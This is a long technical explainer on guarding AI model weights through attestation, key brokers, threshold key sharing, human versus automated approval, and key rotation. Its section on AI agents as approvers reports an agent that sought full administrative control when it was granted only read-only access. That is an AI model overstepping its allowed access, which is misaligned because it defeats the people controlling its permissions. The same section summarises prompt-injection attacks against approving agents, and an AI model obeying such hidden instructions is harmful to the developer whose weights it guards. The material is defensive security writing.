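Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep a program's memory private even from the people who run the machine. The processor runs the program in a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, whose memory it encrypts and stops the surrounding operating system from reading. The processor can also sign an attestation report on the program inside. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that cloud customers use these features to hide their data from the cloud provider and to confirm that the provider ran the right code. Some GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI models, have similar features, so a key broker can require reports from both the processor and the GPU before it releases a data key.

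### One key release, step by step

Suppose a machine needs to load the 2 TB checkpoint. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with a one-time public key added to protect the delivery.

1. The machine starts a protected virtual machine from a disk image that the developer has approved. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement. Changing a single byte of that software would change the measurement.
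2. The software inside generates a key pair for this request. The private half stays in the protected memory.
3. The verifier, a service that checks reports, sends a challenge, which is a random number it uses only once.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the one-time public key. The GPU signs its own report in answer to the same challenge.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, follows the certificates back to the chip makers and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
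6. The key broker checks that its policy allows this software to have this checkpoint.
7. The broker obtains the unwrapped data key, encrypts it to the one-time public key and sends it.
8. The software recovers the data key and decrypts the checkpoint inside the protected memory.

The challenge stops a thief from reusing an old report. The thief could still forward a fresh challenge to a genuine machine and present that machine's report as their own. The broker would accept the report, but it encrypts its reply with the one-time public key, so only the genuine machine could decrypt it.

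The GPU's report is not enough without the processor's. Intel recommends checking the two together, because the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and controls the data that flows to it.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA signs and supplies the approved values, called "golden" measurements, for its own components. Whoever built the program that runs the model has to supply the measurement for that program. A verifier can also reject a machine because its firmware is unexpected, a security feature is off or the maker has revoked a certificate.

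### Who is trusted with what?

NVIDIA published a reference architecture in 2026 for companies that run another developer's model on their own servers. The developer wants to keep its weights secret from the company, which wants to keep its own data secret from the developer. The table summarizes the division of trust in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

| Party | Trusted to | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
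| Model provider | Define the approved software and protect the model | The customer's stored data or logs |
| Customer | Decide what data may enter the service | Decrypted weights or model keys |
| Server operator | Launch the software correctly and keep it available | Decrypted weights, model keys or readable memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Produce verifiable measurements and patch flaws | Model keys, unless it also runs the key-release service |
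| Key-release authority | Enforce the release policy and audit releases | Control of the servers, by default |

This arrangement is meant to stop an administrator from reading the model out of memory or attaching ordinary debugging tools to it. According to NVIDIA, it does not protect against a malicious disk image from the model provider, vulnerable code in the program that runs the model, a compromised key-release administrator, physical attacks, or side channels (leaks through timing and other indirect signs). The operator can still switch the machine off.

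The list of approved measurements needs as much protection as the key. Anyone who can add an entry can approve a program that copies the weights elsewhere, and the hardware will then truthfully attest that it is running that program. In NVIDIA's design for virtual machines, the key-release authority owns the list. In the version for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers, the software supplier and the server operator register the measurements, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. A developer using that version should approve every entry itself, because the operator is one of the parties the design is meant to keep away from the weights.

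### Attaching the rules to the weights

A broker that serves many models must apply the right rules to each file. CryptoTensors, the format by Zhu and colleagues that encrypts each block of weights under its own key, stores the rules in the file's header. The header stays readable so that ordinary software can locate data in the file, but a digital signature makes any changes to it detectable. The loading program checks one set of rules on the machine. It then sends the header and the machine's measurements to the broker, which checks the signature and a second set of rules before returning the master key.

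Someone who controls an unprotected machine can alter the loading program to skip its own check, so only the broker's check can stop them. The broker must also be configured in advance to accept signatures only from specified signers. Otherwise a thief could copy the wrapped keys into a new header with laxer rules and sign it with their own key.

The prototype made loading much slower. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a model with 32 billion parameters took 112 seconds to load instead of 7.6. Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about eightfold in vLLM, but the slowdowns they measured for six models range from 6 to 20 times. At the rate for the largest model, one machine would need nearly an hour to load 2 TB, compared with about four minutes unencrypted. Once loaded, the models ran at almost the same speed as before. Most of the delay came from copying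 data, and better software could shorten it. The benchmarks do not include attestation, and Zhu and colleagues leave a full demonstration with a remote broker for future work.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a format that focuses on the decision to release a key. Each manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian who operates the key-release service both sign it. The broker keeps a record of the manifest it trusts, so a machine cannot substitute a more permissive one, even one with valid signatures.

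The manifest also requires the machine to renew its authorisation at set intervals after the key is released, and to stop serving the model and erase the key if it fails to renew. This helps when a contract lapses, but it relies on the software that already has the key to erase it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE acknowledges that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that the key is gone from memory.

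Siddique also describes a small test in which the broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused a program with a different measurement. Both programs used made-up attestation reports, so the test shows that the rule works but not that any hardware kept a secret. The format's public test suite has the same limitation because its 91 checks rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on protected AMD and Intel servers. The specification has not yet reached version 1.0.

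A matching measurement does not mean the software is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, a machine running it passes every check and can still export them. Somebody therefore has to read the program, including the libraries it loads, before its measurement goes on the list.

### Replacing one broker with several

Both formats depend on a broker that makes the right decision. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated setup in which one product from the company Fortanix checks the attestation and another releases the key. An intruder or corrupt administrator who controlled both products could send data keys to any machine, whatever the manifest required.

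A threshold can remove this single point of failure. EigenAI, a platform for checking the output of AI models, divides a private key among several key services. The key protects users' prompts and the model's answers, not model weights, but the same method would work for a wrapping key. If someone disputes an answer, other machines must decrypt the original request and run it again. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a machine gets the key.

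1. The machine starts the approved software in a protected environment and produces a signed report.
2. Each key service checks for itself that the report is genuine and recent and that the measurement is on its approved list.
3. Each service that accepts the report opens an encrypted connection to the protected environment and sends its share.
4. Once the machine has t shares, it rebuilds the private key in protected memory and decrypts the request.
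5. When it has finished, it erases the key.

Every machine that passes the check therefore ends up with the whole private key, so a flaw in the approved software could expose everything encrypted to that key, not just the disputed request. EigenAI limits the damage by changing the key periodically and having the services refuse requests for retired keys.

For model weights, a developer can use threshold decryption to avoid rebuilding the wrapping key. Each broker checks the report before encrypting its part to the machine's one-time public key.

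| Arrangement | Where the wrapping key is whole | Where the data key is whole |
|---|---|---|
| One broker with an HSM | In the HSM | In the HSM, often in the broker, and in the machine's protected memory |
| Several brokers that send shares | In the machine's protected memory | In the machine's protected memory |
| Several brokers that send partial decryptions | Nowhere | In the machine's protected memory |

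Five brokers that use the same online verification service can all be deceived at once. NVIDIA offers a verifier that each broker can run locally instead. Each broker should also issue its own challenge and keep its own copy of the approved list. All five would still rely on the chip makers' certificates.

### What still has to be trusted

A chip maker's certificates authenticate each processor's signing key. If the maker certified a fake processor, or a thief stole the keys it uses to sign certificates, every broker would accept false reports about which software was running. Outsiders also struggle to check the hardware's design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study of confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

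A thief can also take the signing key from an individual processor. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that were fully up to date and in good standing. The attack, made public in October 2025, required physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. With an extracted key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer.

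The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software with no protection, by presenting a genuine GPU report from another computer. Requiring a report from a second manufacturer therefore added no obstacle, because the system relied on the processor to confirm its connection to the GPU. On AMD servers, the researchers recovered a secret key from inside a protected virtual machine, so physical access can also expose secrets that a genuine machine has already received.

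The makers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. It also names two earlier attacks from 2025, Wiretap and Battering RAM, which affected an older generation of its servers. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory.

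The makers' position is reasonable for a data centre with guards, locked racks and an operator whom the customer trusts, but it is much less reassuring when a developer sends a model to a customer's own building. Weight Custody Manifest is designed for the latter situation. Siddique says it "protects the model from the customer", but the customer has physical access to the machine. Pogorelec points out that no one can tell from a valid signature whether someone has extracted the signing key, and that OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks without presenting the problem as solved.

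Splitting the wrapping key does not help here, because a thief can use one forged report with every broker that accepts it. Restricting which processors may receive keys is more effective. If brokers accept a report from any genuine processor, a thief can buy a server, take as long as needed to extract its key, and then request a checkpoint. If they accept only individual processors that the developer has registered, the thief must get physical access to one of those. Chuang and colleagues describe this approach and a looser one, in which brokers verify that the hardware is in a secure location. Several blockchain projects are adopting both.

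A registered processor's safety depends on the physical security of the room it is in. A developer can therefore restrict its most valuable checkpoints to machines in buildings that it or a trusted operator guards, and can send customers only models whose theft it could tolerate.

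## When should people approve a decryption, and when should machines?

A key broker can check an attestation report and release a data key within seconds, at any hour. A quorum of people takes minutes or hours, but its members can ask why someone wants the weights. The choice between them depends on how often a request comes up and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

### How often a machine needs the key

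Some operations that sound sensitive don't require the key. A training run from scratch begins with random weights, so it has nothing to decrypt. Staff can also copy an encrypted checkpoint to another site without the key. They need the key only when a machine there first loads the model.

The restart figures below come from published training runs, and the rest are illustrative.

| Event | Rough frequency |
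|---|---|
| Starting a run from an existing model | A few times a month |
| Restarting a large run after a fault | Two to eight times a day |
| Starting or restarting serving machines | 140 times a day, if a thousand machines each reload once a week |
| Evaluating checkpoints | 14 times a day, if a run saves every ten minutes and staff test every tenth checkpoint |
| First load at a new site | A few times a year |

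### What a quorum would cost a training run

Large training runs stop often because thousands of GPUs work in step, and a fault in one can halt them all. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or 7.8 a day. If a quorum had needed 30 minutes to approve each restart, the cluster would have been idle for about 3.9 hours per day of training, or 16%.

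More recent runs have the same problem. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two jobs on 9,600 GPUs, with counts that include restarts to change the code. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports 103 recoveries during the main training of Beam, the company's open model.

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Per day | Time lost to a 30-minute quorum |
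|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 7.8 | 8.7 days (16%) |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | 175 | 1.9 | 3.6 days (4%) |
| ByteDance, one-month job | 9,600 | 125 | 4.2 | 2.6 days (9%) |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 in 20.2 days | 5.1 | 2.1 days (11%) |

Approvers could start work while the machines were still recovering, but this would save little time. Beam's median recovery took 9.7 minutes, so a quorum that took 30 minutes to approve would hold up the cluster for at least another 20. Requiring a quorum would also bring people back into a process that developers have automated. Only three of Llama 3's interruptions needed significant manual work. At ByteDance, most kinds of fault took less than two minutes on average to fix once the system had located them.

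Human approval causes more delay as the cluster grows. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link fails once in five years on average. The first failure would stop a job less than half an hour after it started. If every such failure required a 30-minute approval, the cluster would spend more time waiting than training.

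### Saving a checkpoint without approval

With a public wrapping key, as in threshold ElGamal, a training job can save checkpoints without any approver. Once the job has erased its copy of the data key, reading a checkpoint back requires t holders of private-key shares. A run that saves every ten minutes and restarts five times a day makes 144 saves and five reads daily, so only about 3% of these operations need approval.

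A developer that avoids public-key wrapping because of quantum computers can get much the same effect by keeping a symmetric wrapping key in an HSM and letting training machines use it to wrap data keys but not unwrap them.

Write-only access protects the earlier checkpoints and the company's other models, which the training machine cannot decrypt, but not the weights in that machine's own memory.

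The public key must be genuine, though it need not be secret. An intruder who replaces it with their own key can decrypt every later checkpoint, and nobody will notice until a restart fails. The key should therefore be part of the software that the processor measures, not a setting in a separate file. Because anyone can encrypt a file to a public key, an intruder could also plant a false checkpoint for the next restart to load. To prevent this, the job should sign each checkpoint, and the brokers should refuse to unwrap the data key of any unsigned checkpoint.

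Some restarts don't read a stored checkpoint. ByteDance's system keeps a backup of each machine's state in the memory of other machines, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both copies. Beam's training included reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks. During that stage, most of the GPUs were generating answers and got updated weights directly from the training machines' memory. About 16 of the 99 recorded failures affected the training machines, so only those required a stored checkpoint.

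These transfers bypass the split key. Any machine that the training job accepts receives the weights, whether or not a broker would have approved it. A developer that relies on these transfers should make each new machine pass the same attestation check before the others send it anything.

### Two levels of approval

The two kinds of approver can work at different levels. People approve a release policy in advance, and brokers then answer individual requests within it. For a training run, the policy would specify:

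- the measurement of the approved software, including its settings
- the machines that may receive a data key
- the checkpoints they may open, normally only those the run itself has signed
- the dates on which the policy starts and ends
- the number of releases allowed per day and in total

People would also have to approve anything that widens access, such as a new program, another cluster, an export to a new site or a change of approvers. These decisions are rare, and a mistake in one could expose a model repeatedly.

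Vault, the secrets server, divides the work in a similar way. HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal* recommends automatic unsealing for most users, but rare operations, such as creating an all-powerful root credential, still require a quorum of people who hold a separate set of shares.

AWS offers human approval as a service called Multi-party approval. Customers can use it to protect access to isolated backups and to control which root certificates their payment keys depend on. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* advises against using the service for operations that cannot wait.

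In the two-level design, if the brokers hold the shares of the wrapping key, only their software enforces the policy that people signed. An intruder who takes over t brokers can then decrypt checkpoints without anyone's approval. A developer can limit the damage by using two wrapping keys. The brokers hold shares of the first, which protects only the models in current use. People hold the shares of the second offline, and it protects archived checkpoints, which no machine needs to open quickly.

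### Following one run

Suppose a developer trains a model on a cluster arranged like Beam's, which used 16 of the 18 machines in each of 96 racks and kept the other two as spares. Before the run, three of five approvers review the software and sign a policy that lasts 30 days and allows 12 releases a day. The policy lists all 1,728 machines, including the 192 spares, because the brokers would otherwise reject a replacement. Beam's spares ran lower-priority jobs while on standby, so a spare needs a fresh attestation before it joins.

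At 2 a.m. on the third night, a GPU fails. The scheduler swaps in a spare, the machines that will read the checkpoint send their reports, and three of the five brokers return their parts of the decryption. Training resumes, and nobody has to wake an approver. If each broker is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than three are available about 0.001% of the time.

If restarts came at random times and averaged 5.1 a day, about one such run in twenty would exceed 12 releases on at least one day. Real failures cluster, so runs would exceed 12 more often than that. Beam, for example, crashed 19 times before it had returned to full speed after the previous restart. When a run reaches the limit, the system should therefore call the staff on duty, who could allow a few more releases to the same machines and software.

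Software changes need more attention than hardware faults because each change produces a new measurement. Reflection froze its code for the run but still had to add fixes during it. In ByteDance's one-month job, engineers changed the code or data 31 times, about once a day. At 30 minutes each, approving these changes would take 15.5 hours in total, but the cluster could keep running during the reviews because ByteDance's system can hold a change until the next failure forces a restart. Going back to an earlier version needs no new approval while that version remains on the approved list, so someone has to remove any version with a known security flaw.

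Now suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Sunday a bug crashes the run every time it starts. Engineers have a fix, but the brokers don't recognise its measurement, and only two of the five approvers answer. In AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults*, a request ends when enough people approve or deny it, or when it expires. The developer's system should likewise refuse a request if too few people approve it in time.

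The engineers can first try the previous approved version. If that fails too, they can wait. Eight idle hours would add less than 2% to a 20-day run. A standing rule that two approvers are enough in an emergency would save those hours, but it would also turn a 3-of-5 quorum into a 2-of-5 quorum for anyone able to cause or fake an emergency.

Waiting is harder when customers depend on the model. Google recommends designing recovery to go as quickly as possible, "guarded by policy". The developer could approve an emergency policy in advance that allows only a tested older version, and only on machines already registered. It could also appoint approvers in several time zones. If an intruder may control the usual approval system, staff need another way to reach the approvers. AWS, for example, lets customers set up a separate recovery account from which a team can approve access to backups if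 the main account may have been compromised.

The end date can also cause an outage. Credentials that identified Beam's software to other systems expired during the run and crashed it. A release policy that expires unnoticed would block the next restart, though it would not stop a job already running. The brokers should warn the approvers a week ahead so that they have time for a proper review.

### Approvers who stop reading

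Two levels are also meant to prevent approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code, a programming agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on.

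Anthropic sells the automated check, so it has an interest in this result. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and a trained custodian of a valuable model would probably be more careful. But a custodian who had to approve every reload by the table's thousand serving machines would handle 50 requests in little more than one shift, and nearly all of them would be genuine.

Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. Users must have rejected many of those plans because they disagreed with the approach, not because they had spotted a danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with an occasional proposal than with a stream of small requests, which favours asking custodians to approve policies instead of individual restarts.

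Since May, approvers of access to AWS's isolated backups have had to enter a six-digit code from an email when they vote (AWS, 2026). The code makes it harder to vote in someone else's name, but an approver can enter it without reading the request. As a better safeguard, the developer could copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally sending its approvers a false request that cannot release anything and counting how many refuse it. An approver who keeps approving false requests needs retraining or fewer requests to review.

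### What automatic release lets through

Automated brokers avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they approve any request that fits the policy, whoever sends it, as Binance's signing service did. The most dangerous mistake is therefore a policy that allows too much. Reflection built one software image for training, restarts and debugging sessions, which was sensible because it planned to publish the model's weights. If the weights were secret, approving such an image could let anyone who can open a debugging session read them from a machine that had passed every check. Debugging tools belong in a separate image that can decrypt only test models.

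A thief needs only one release, so a limit on the number of releases is more useful as an alarm than as a barrier. A broker can detect suspicious requests more precisely by comparing each one with what the training run is doing. A run should exist in only one place, so if a second group of machines requests its latest checkpoint while the first is still making progress, the broker should refuse and alert a person. The broker should also check that a fault or planned stop was recorded before each restart. A separate monitoring system should supply that record, because an intruder who controls the scheduler could fake it or crash the job deliberately.

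Delays suit requests that are never urgent. A 24-hour wait before the first release at a new site would give every approver time to object, including those who did not vote. Even a ten-minute delay before each restart would have held Beam up for about 17 hours in total.

When an alarm proves real, one person should be able to halt all releases, as a single privileged operator can in Vault by sealing the server. A healthy training run would continue after the halt until it needed a restart. At Beam's rate of failure, that would take nearly five hours on average, which gives staff some time to investigate. The plan must also specify who can disconnect or shut down machines that already have the weights.

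Staff should rehearse this with an unimportant checkpoint during a planned stop. They should check whether every broker refuses the next request and measure how long it takes until the last one does. The rehearsal will reveal any broker still using an old copy of the policy. Three such brokers would be enough to release the key in a real theft.

### Should an AI agent count as an approver?

An AI agent could read a thousand lines of changed code at 3 a.m., compare a request with the logs and answer within a minute. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a tired person behind an automated check gained almost nothing. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked only six of those, or about 5%, compared with their overall catch rate of 13.6%.

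Those figures support letting an agent take part in approvals, but not letting its vote replace a person's. Three agents built on one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they should count as one approver at most. Whoever can change an agent's instructions controls its vote, so the agent is not independent of the engineers who run it. Its approval also would not satisfy rules that require two authorised people, such as NIST's definition of dual authorization.

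A thief can also hide instructions to the agent in the request or in the code under review. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a comparable mode. But the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, and a thief after a frontier model's weights would tune them against the actual approver. In a separate exercise, the check missed 7% of attacks written to defeat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

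Agents will often make the requests too, since they already manage clusters. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to take a role with full administrative control. An agent should never approve its own request or a request from another copy of the same model, and no model should help decide who receives its own weights.

It is safer to give an agent the power to refuse than the power to approve. If an agent must clear each policy change before it goes to the human quorum, a fooled agent leaves the developer no worse off than having no agent, provided the approvers don't become less careful because the agent has already checked. False refusals would cause delays, so there needs to be a way to have a person review them. Anthropic's check returns control to the user after three refusals in a row.

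Named people would still give the final approval. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual's draft and not a standard, proposes a format for recording it. A named person signs a record of one exact action, and the record includes a hash of the action, the policy it falls under, a number that prevents reuse and a period of validity. For model weights, three such signatures could authorise a release policy, and agents could then request restarts within it.

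## How are keys and shares replaced when checkpoints are very large?

Engineers use "rotation" to mean replacing the shares of the wrapping key, the wrapping key itself, or the data keys that encrypt the checkpoints. Each operation addresses a different kind of leak. Depending on the operation, the developer must rewrite anywhere from 160 bytes to several petabytes (a petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB).

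The table assumes that the developer has stored 500 training checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model. Each parameter takes 14 bytes: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. One checkpoint therefore fills 14 TB, and 500 fill 7 PB.

| Operation | What changes | Leak it answers | Data rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refresh | The shares, but not the wrapping key | A thief has fewer than t shares | 160 bytes |
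| Rewrapping | The wrapping key and the encrypted copies of the data keys | A thief has the wrapping key but no wrapped data keys | 16 kB |
| Re-encryption | The data keys and the files | A thief has data keys but not the files | 7 PB |

The automatic rotation that cloud key services offer usually does less than any of these. The service makes a new wrapping key for future files and keeps the old one to unwrap earlier data keys. A thief with the old key can still unwrap any data key wrapped before the change.

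### Refreshing the shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) shows how holders can replace their shares without changing or rebuilding the secret. They add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero to the polynomial that defines the shares. This changes the shares but not the value at zero, which is the secret.

1. Each holder picks a random polynomial of degree at most t−1 with a constant term of zero.
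2. Each holder privately sends every other holder the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number.
3. Each holder adds all the values to their old share, then erases the old share and the values.

In the 3-of-5 example, the secret is 42 and the arithmetic is modulo 97. Suppose the five holders' polynomials add up to 10x + 3x².

| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
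| 1 | 64 | 13 | 77 |
| 2 | 96 | 32 | 31 |
| 3 | 41 | 57 | 1 |
| 4 | 93 | 88 | 84 |
| 5 | 58 | 28 | 86 |

Holders 1, 3 and 5 can check the result with the same Lagrange weights as before: 14 × 77 + 23 × 1 + 61 × 86 = 6347, which leaves a remainder of 42. Old and new shares do not combine, so a thief who puts the old shares of holders 1 and 3 together with the new share of holder 5 gets 4 instead of 42.

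An attacker with two old shares and two new ones still learns nothing about the secret. For any guess at the secret, one polynomial fits the guess and the old shares, and another fits the guess and the new shares. The difference between them is a polynomial with a constant term of zero, and the holders were as likely to add it as any other such polynomial.

A corrupt holder could use a constant term other than zero, which would change the secret and make every wrapped data key unreadable. The holders can prevent this by publishing commitments, as they do when they generate a key. The commitment to a constant term of zero is g^0 = 1, so anyone can detect a nonzero term. Under threshold ElGamal, the public key stays the same, so training machines can keep saving checkpoints during the refresh.

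### A thief who moves from holder to holder

Refreshing the shares is meant to stop a thief who breaks into one holder's server this year and another's next year. The thief must collect t shares between two refreshes, instead of having the whole life of the key to do it. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. Weekly refreshes cut the thief's time from five years to one week.

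If each share has a 2% chance of leaking unnoticed each year, the chance that a thief collects three shares of a 3-of-5 key over ten years is 4.6% without refreshes, about 0.08% with yearly refreshes and about 0.0006% with monthly ones. But if there is also a 0.1% chance each year of a flaw that exposes every share at once, that adds about 1% over the decade, however often the holders refresh. Once they refresh yearly, they gain more from making the shares independent than from refreshing monthly.

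These figures also assume that the holders erase their old shares. If the thief copied old shares 1 and 3 last year and now finds holder 5's old share, 58, in a server backup, the three old shares give 42. A log that recorded the added amount is just as harmful, because subtracting that amount from the new share gives the old one (86 − 28 = 58). Holders also need to erase old shares from backup smartcards and synchronised HSMs.

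A refresh does not remove malware from a holder's server, so malware still running there receives the new share. Herzberg and colleagues assume that a reboot procedure removes the intruder once someone detects the break-in, and they count a server that is corrupt during a refresh as corrupt in the periods before and after it. A developer should therefore reinstall each server from a trusted copy before the refresh.

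The messages between holders are another weak point. An eavesdropper who records every message to and from holder 5 and later breaks the encryption can work out the 28. Herzberg and colleagues therefore renew both the shares and the keys that protect the messages.

Their scheme tolerates corruption of fewer than half the holders in each period. That is enough for a 3-of-5 key, which has to withstand two corrupt holders, but not for a 5-of-7 key, which has to withstand four. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) addresses refreshes with a dishonest majority. The 1995 scheme also needs a common clock and prompt message delivery, and an attacker may be able to disrupt both by flooding the network. *APSS* (Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse) gives a protocol that works without those assumptions.

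Nikov, Nikova and Preneel found attacks on existing schemes that combine refreshing with verifiable shares, and proposed repairs, so a developer should not improvise a refresh protocol from the three steps above.

Key brokers that are always online can refresh their shares every week without anyone's help. People who keep smartcards in different cities can't, so they might refresh once a year, when they meet to prove that they still have their shares.

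### Replacing a lost share or a holder

A holder who misses a refresh or whose smartcard fails no longer has a usable share. The other holders can rebuild that share without revealing it, or their own, to anyone else. They again add a random polynomial, but this one is zero at the missing holder's number.

Suppose holder 5 has lost the share 86. Holders 1, 2 and 3 jointly pick a random polynomial that is zero modulo 97 at x = 5, here 92 + 83x + 3x², and add its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 to their respective shares. They send holder 5 the results, 61, 10 and 78. Interpolating at x = 5 gives 3 × 61 − 8 × 10 + 6 × 78 = 571, or 86 modulo 97. The polynomial hides the three senders' shares from holder 5 but doesn't change the recovered share, since it adds zero at x = 5.

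To move the key to new people or a new threshold, each of t old holders splits their share among the new holders, using a polynomial of the degree the new threshold requires. Each new holder multiplies the pieces they receive by the old holders' Lagrange weights and adds them up. Because the same weighted sum of the old shares gives the secret, each new holder's total is a share of that secret. To move from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7, three old holders would each split their share into seven pieces using a polynomial of degree at most three.

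The old shares still work under the old threshold until their holders erase them. Nobody can ensure that a dismissed officer erases an old share, but that share is harmless if at least three of the other four holders have erased theirs. If three of the original five keep theirs, they can open every checkpoint, however high the new threshold is. Resharing is therefore a good response when a holder resigns, but a suspected conspiracy among holders calls for a new wrapping key instead.

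### What rewrapping and re-encryption cost

To rewrap, the developer unwraps each data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with the new one. The 500 data keys total 16 kB. Even if each checkpoint had 707 data keys, as one model did in the format of Zhu and colleagues, they would total only about 11 MB, so approvals and checks take up most of the time.

Rewrapping briefly brings all 500 data keys to one place. An ordinary server could leak them, so rewrapping should happen inside an HSM or on a machine that has passed attestation. Before deleting the old wrapped keys, staff should unwrap each newly wrapped key and use it to decrypt a small piece of its checkpoint. ICANN similarly kept the option of returning to the old root key until it had evidence that resolvers could use the new one.

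Deleting the old wrapped keys is harder if a copy sits beside each checkpoint on backup tapes. A developer can avoid this by keeping the wrapped keys in a small separate database. A thief who steals a tape then gets no wrapped key, and the next rewrapping changes only the database and its backups. The database needs several copies, because losing it would be as bad as losing the wrapping key.

Rewrapping the data keys is often too late once the wrapping key has been stolen. The thief needs to copy only the 16 kB of wrapped data keys to obtain all 500 data keys, and a copy that small is unlikely to set off an alarm. The thief can then decrypt any of the files, including those stolen after the rewrapping. Unless the logs show that nobody copied the wrapped keys, the developer should assume that the data keys have leaked and re-encrypt the files with new ones.

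Re-encrypting 7 PB at 100 GB/s takes 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours. The storage system has to read 7 PB and write 7 PB in that time. The machines doing the work hold decrypted weights, so they need as much protection as machines that serve the model. This is manageable once a year, but doing it weekly would occupy the system about 12% of the time.

After a leak, the developer should re-encrypt the finished model first, because its 2 TB file takes only 20 seconds. Many of the other checkpoints may not be worth keeping. If the developer keeps only 20 of the 500 and deletes the rest, the job shrinks to 280 TB and takes about 47 minutes.

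### How long should a key stay in use?

Revision 5 of NIST's general guide to key management suggests wrapping with a key for at most two years and unwrapping with it for up to three years after that. A developer who wants to open a checkpoint after six years would have to rewrap its data key with a newer wrapping key before the old key's unwrapping period ends.

Replacing a key regularly limits how much one leak exposes, but only if old files stay protected by the old keys. Suppose a developer makes a new wrapping key every quarter. If it leaves earlier data keys wrapped under the old keys, a leaked wrapping key exposes only one quarter's checkpoints, but after five years there are twenty keys to guard and back up. If it instead rewraps every data key each quarter and destroys the old wrapping key, it has only one key to guard, but a leak of that key exposes every checkpoint. Using a separate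 wrapping key for each model is a reasonable compromise, because it limits the damage from a leak without adding new keys every quarter.

### Encrypting a file that is too long for AES-GCM

GCM, the usual mode of AES for stored files, cannot encrypt a 2 TB checkpoint in one operation. It combines a nonce (a number used only once) with a 32-bit counter, encrypts the result to produce 16 unpredictable bytes, and XORs those bytes with the next 16 bytes of the file. The counter allows 2^32 − 2 of these 16-byte blocks, or about 69 GB. After that it would repeat, and the same bytes would mask two parts of the file. A 2 TB checkpoint must therefore be split into at least 30 pieces, and a 14 TB checkpoint into at least 204.

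Each piece needs its own nonce under a given data key. If two pieces share one, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the mask and leaves the XOR of the two originals. This is especially dangerous when a developer has further trained a published model. If the first checkpoint is almost identical to that model, a thief can use the published weights to recover the mask, then read a later checkpoint encrypted with the same key and nonce. Repeated nonces also let an attacker forge authentication tags.

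If each save uses a new data key, the piece's number can serve as the nonce. If a job crashes halfway through a save and restarts from piece 0 with the same data key, it may encrypt different weights with nonces it has already used, so it should discard the key and generate another. When many machines save parts of a checkpoint at once, each needs its own range of nonces or its own key. Nonces can also be random, but NIST then limits each key to 2^32 encryptions to keep the chance of a repeat below one in four billion.

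Smaller pieces are more practical than 69 GB ones, because a machine should check a piece's tag before using any of it. Splitting a 14 TB checkpoint into 64 MB pieces produces 218,750 of them. If each tag covers only the contents of its piece, an attacker can swap two pieces or drop the last thousand without making any remaining tag invalid. Each tag should therefore also cover the checkpoint's identifier, the piece's number and the total number of pieces.

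### Updatable encryption

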